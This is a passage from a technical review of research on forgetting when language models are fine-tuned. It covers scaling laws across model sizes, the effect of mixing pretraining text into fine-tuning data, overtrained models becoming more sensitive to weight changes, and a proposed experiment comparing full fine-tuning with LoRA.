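The constants for arXiv imply that fine-tuning on 9 million tokens of its scientific papers raises the loss on pretraining text by about 0.49 nats in the 41-million-parameter model and 0.09 in the 1.27-billion-parameter model. The constant E accounts for 0.06 nats of the increase in both models. Bethune and colleagues explain that continuing to train on pretraining text also raises the loss a little, because the fine-tuning learning rate is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining.

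They also mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. If p is the share of pretraining text, the formula uses (1 + Bp)N in place of N. For arXiv papers, B is 544, so a 1% share reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. Mixing in this text hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. For someone who mainly wants to limit forgetting and has suitable general text, this is much cheaper than moving to a larger model.

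The effect of size is less certain than the formula suggests, because Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned the two largest models at a lower learning rate than the three smaller ones. They set each model's rate to 1/30 of its highest pretraining rate, which gave 0.00001 for the two largest and about 0.000033 for the others. A lower rate usually reduces forgetting, so it may account for some of the apparent benefit of size.

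The researchers fitted the formula only to models with up to 334 million weights, and it predicted the loss of the larger models with an average error of 0.83%. That is a percentage of the total loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning, so the percentage error in the predicted increase could be much larger.

### Why the results conflict

The two studies cover model sizes that barely overlap, so both trends could be real, but differences in method could also explain the conflict. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every BLOOMZ model, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The MedCalc experiments showed that the learning rate alone can change forgetting by more than any difference between sizes here.

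The measures also differ. Accuracy can't fall much below chance unless a model makes systematic mistakes or stops giving valid answers, so it has little room to fall if the model starts near chance. Loss on pretraining text can keep rising because it has no upper limit.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) shows how much the choice of measure matters. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 chat scored 52.0% on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, down from 54.1%, but it gave the same answer as the original model only 67.2% of the time.

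Kalajdzievski's paper gives a scaling law for forgetting, but it uses a single model and varies the rank of LoRA from 8 to 256, so the law is about the number of trained weights and doesn't show how forgetting varies with the size of the pretrained model. Forgetting rose with the number of trained weights and with the number of training steps, but both effects were mostly explained by how well the model had learned the new data. A linear fit of forgetting against fine-tuning loss explained 95% of the variation on instruction data and 97% on news articles, almost regardless of rank.

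Within that range, training fewer weights didn't avoid forgetting at a given level of learning. The experiment had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison. Kalajdzievski varied the rank because pretrained models of different sizes often also differ in their training data and methods, which can matter more than size.

Evidence from neural networks more generally is also mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forgot less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a theoretical study, cites a proof that scale reduces forgetting in linear regression, but also a finding that longer training can remove the benefit of scale. Its own results suggest that the effect of scale depends on whether a network's features change during training. This might help explain the conflicting results in language models, but neither of the two studies of size measured how much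 the features changed.

### Longer pretraining can make models more fragile

Larger models are often pretrained on more data, which can itself affect forgetting. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, kept improving on standard benchmarks up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed at the level of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

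Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so a single badly chosen rate doesn't explain the result. But all the versions came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate fell gradually, so they differed in pretraining learning rate as well as amount of data. To remove this problem, the researchers pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and completed the learning-rate schedule each time.

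They found that the same change to a model's weights does more damage after longer pretraining, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the loss on general web text rose more in models that had seen more tokens. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed the growing sensitivity. Past a certain point, the sensitivity grew faster than the benefit, so the model with added noise got worse even though the original was still improving.

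A simplified linear network shows why this can happen. During pretraining, it learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If every weight then receives noise with variance γ², learning a feature of strength σ changes the noisy network's loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of inputs. Suppose 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 can lower the loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Each new feature improves the network's predictions but also gives the noise something else to disturb, and for weak features the disturbance is larger than the improvement.

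Fine-tuning had similar effects to random noise in the small models. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, more pretraining eventually worsened the loss on general text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two of the six, it also worsened performance on the fine-tuning task. The researchers expect that limiting how far the weights move would help. Their theory predicts that this would delay the damage, but that the model would learn the new task somewhat less well.

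Most of these results measure forgetting, although Springer and colleagues call their general benchmarks "OOD". They didn't compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same versions of a model, so their study doesn't show which method suits a heavily pretrained model better.

The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. Its larger size may have prevented the effect, or it may not have been trained for long enough. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight, while OLMo-7B was trained on about 430 per weight. If this ratio determines when the damage begins, which the study doesn't establish, a model with 7 billion weights would reach that point at about 17.5 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B.

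The same uncertainty affects Bethune and colleagues' results. They pretrained each model on about 100 tokens per weight, from about 5 billion tokens for the smallest model to 100 billion for the largest. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more weights from that of more data.

### How to separate size, data and method

None of these studies compares full fine-tuning, a parameter-efficient method such as LoRA, and weight interpolation on the same out-of-distribution datasets across several model sizes. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it includes only two sizes and doesn't test interpolation on language tasks. The forgetting studies fine-tuned models with at most about 7 billion weights, so even a clear trend in their results would be weak evidence about the largest current models.

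A more informative experiment would use several sizes from one model family, all pretrained on the same text. With four sizes, full fine-tuning and LoRA at four learning rates each, and three random seeds, it would need 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 96 training runs. Interpolation would need no additional training. Repeating the runs with checkpoints saved earlier in pretraining would show the effect of the amount of pretraining data at a fixed model size, as long as each checkpoint had completed its learning-rate schedule.

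The comparison should also account for larger models having fewer errors left to remove. Suppose that, at the same ID accuracy, a small model gets 80% OOD accuracy with full fine-tuning and 84% with LoRA, while a large model gets 95% and 96%. LoRA removes a fifth of the errors in both models, but its lead shrinks from four points to one, so a comparison in points alone would suggest that the choice of method matters less in larger models.

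A team that can't do 96 runs could compare the methods on two smaller models from the family it plans to use. If one method is clearly better at both sizes, it is a reasonable first choice for the larger model. If the ranking changes between sizes, the team should test both methods on the larger model.
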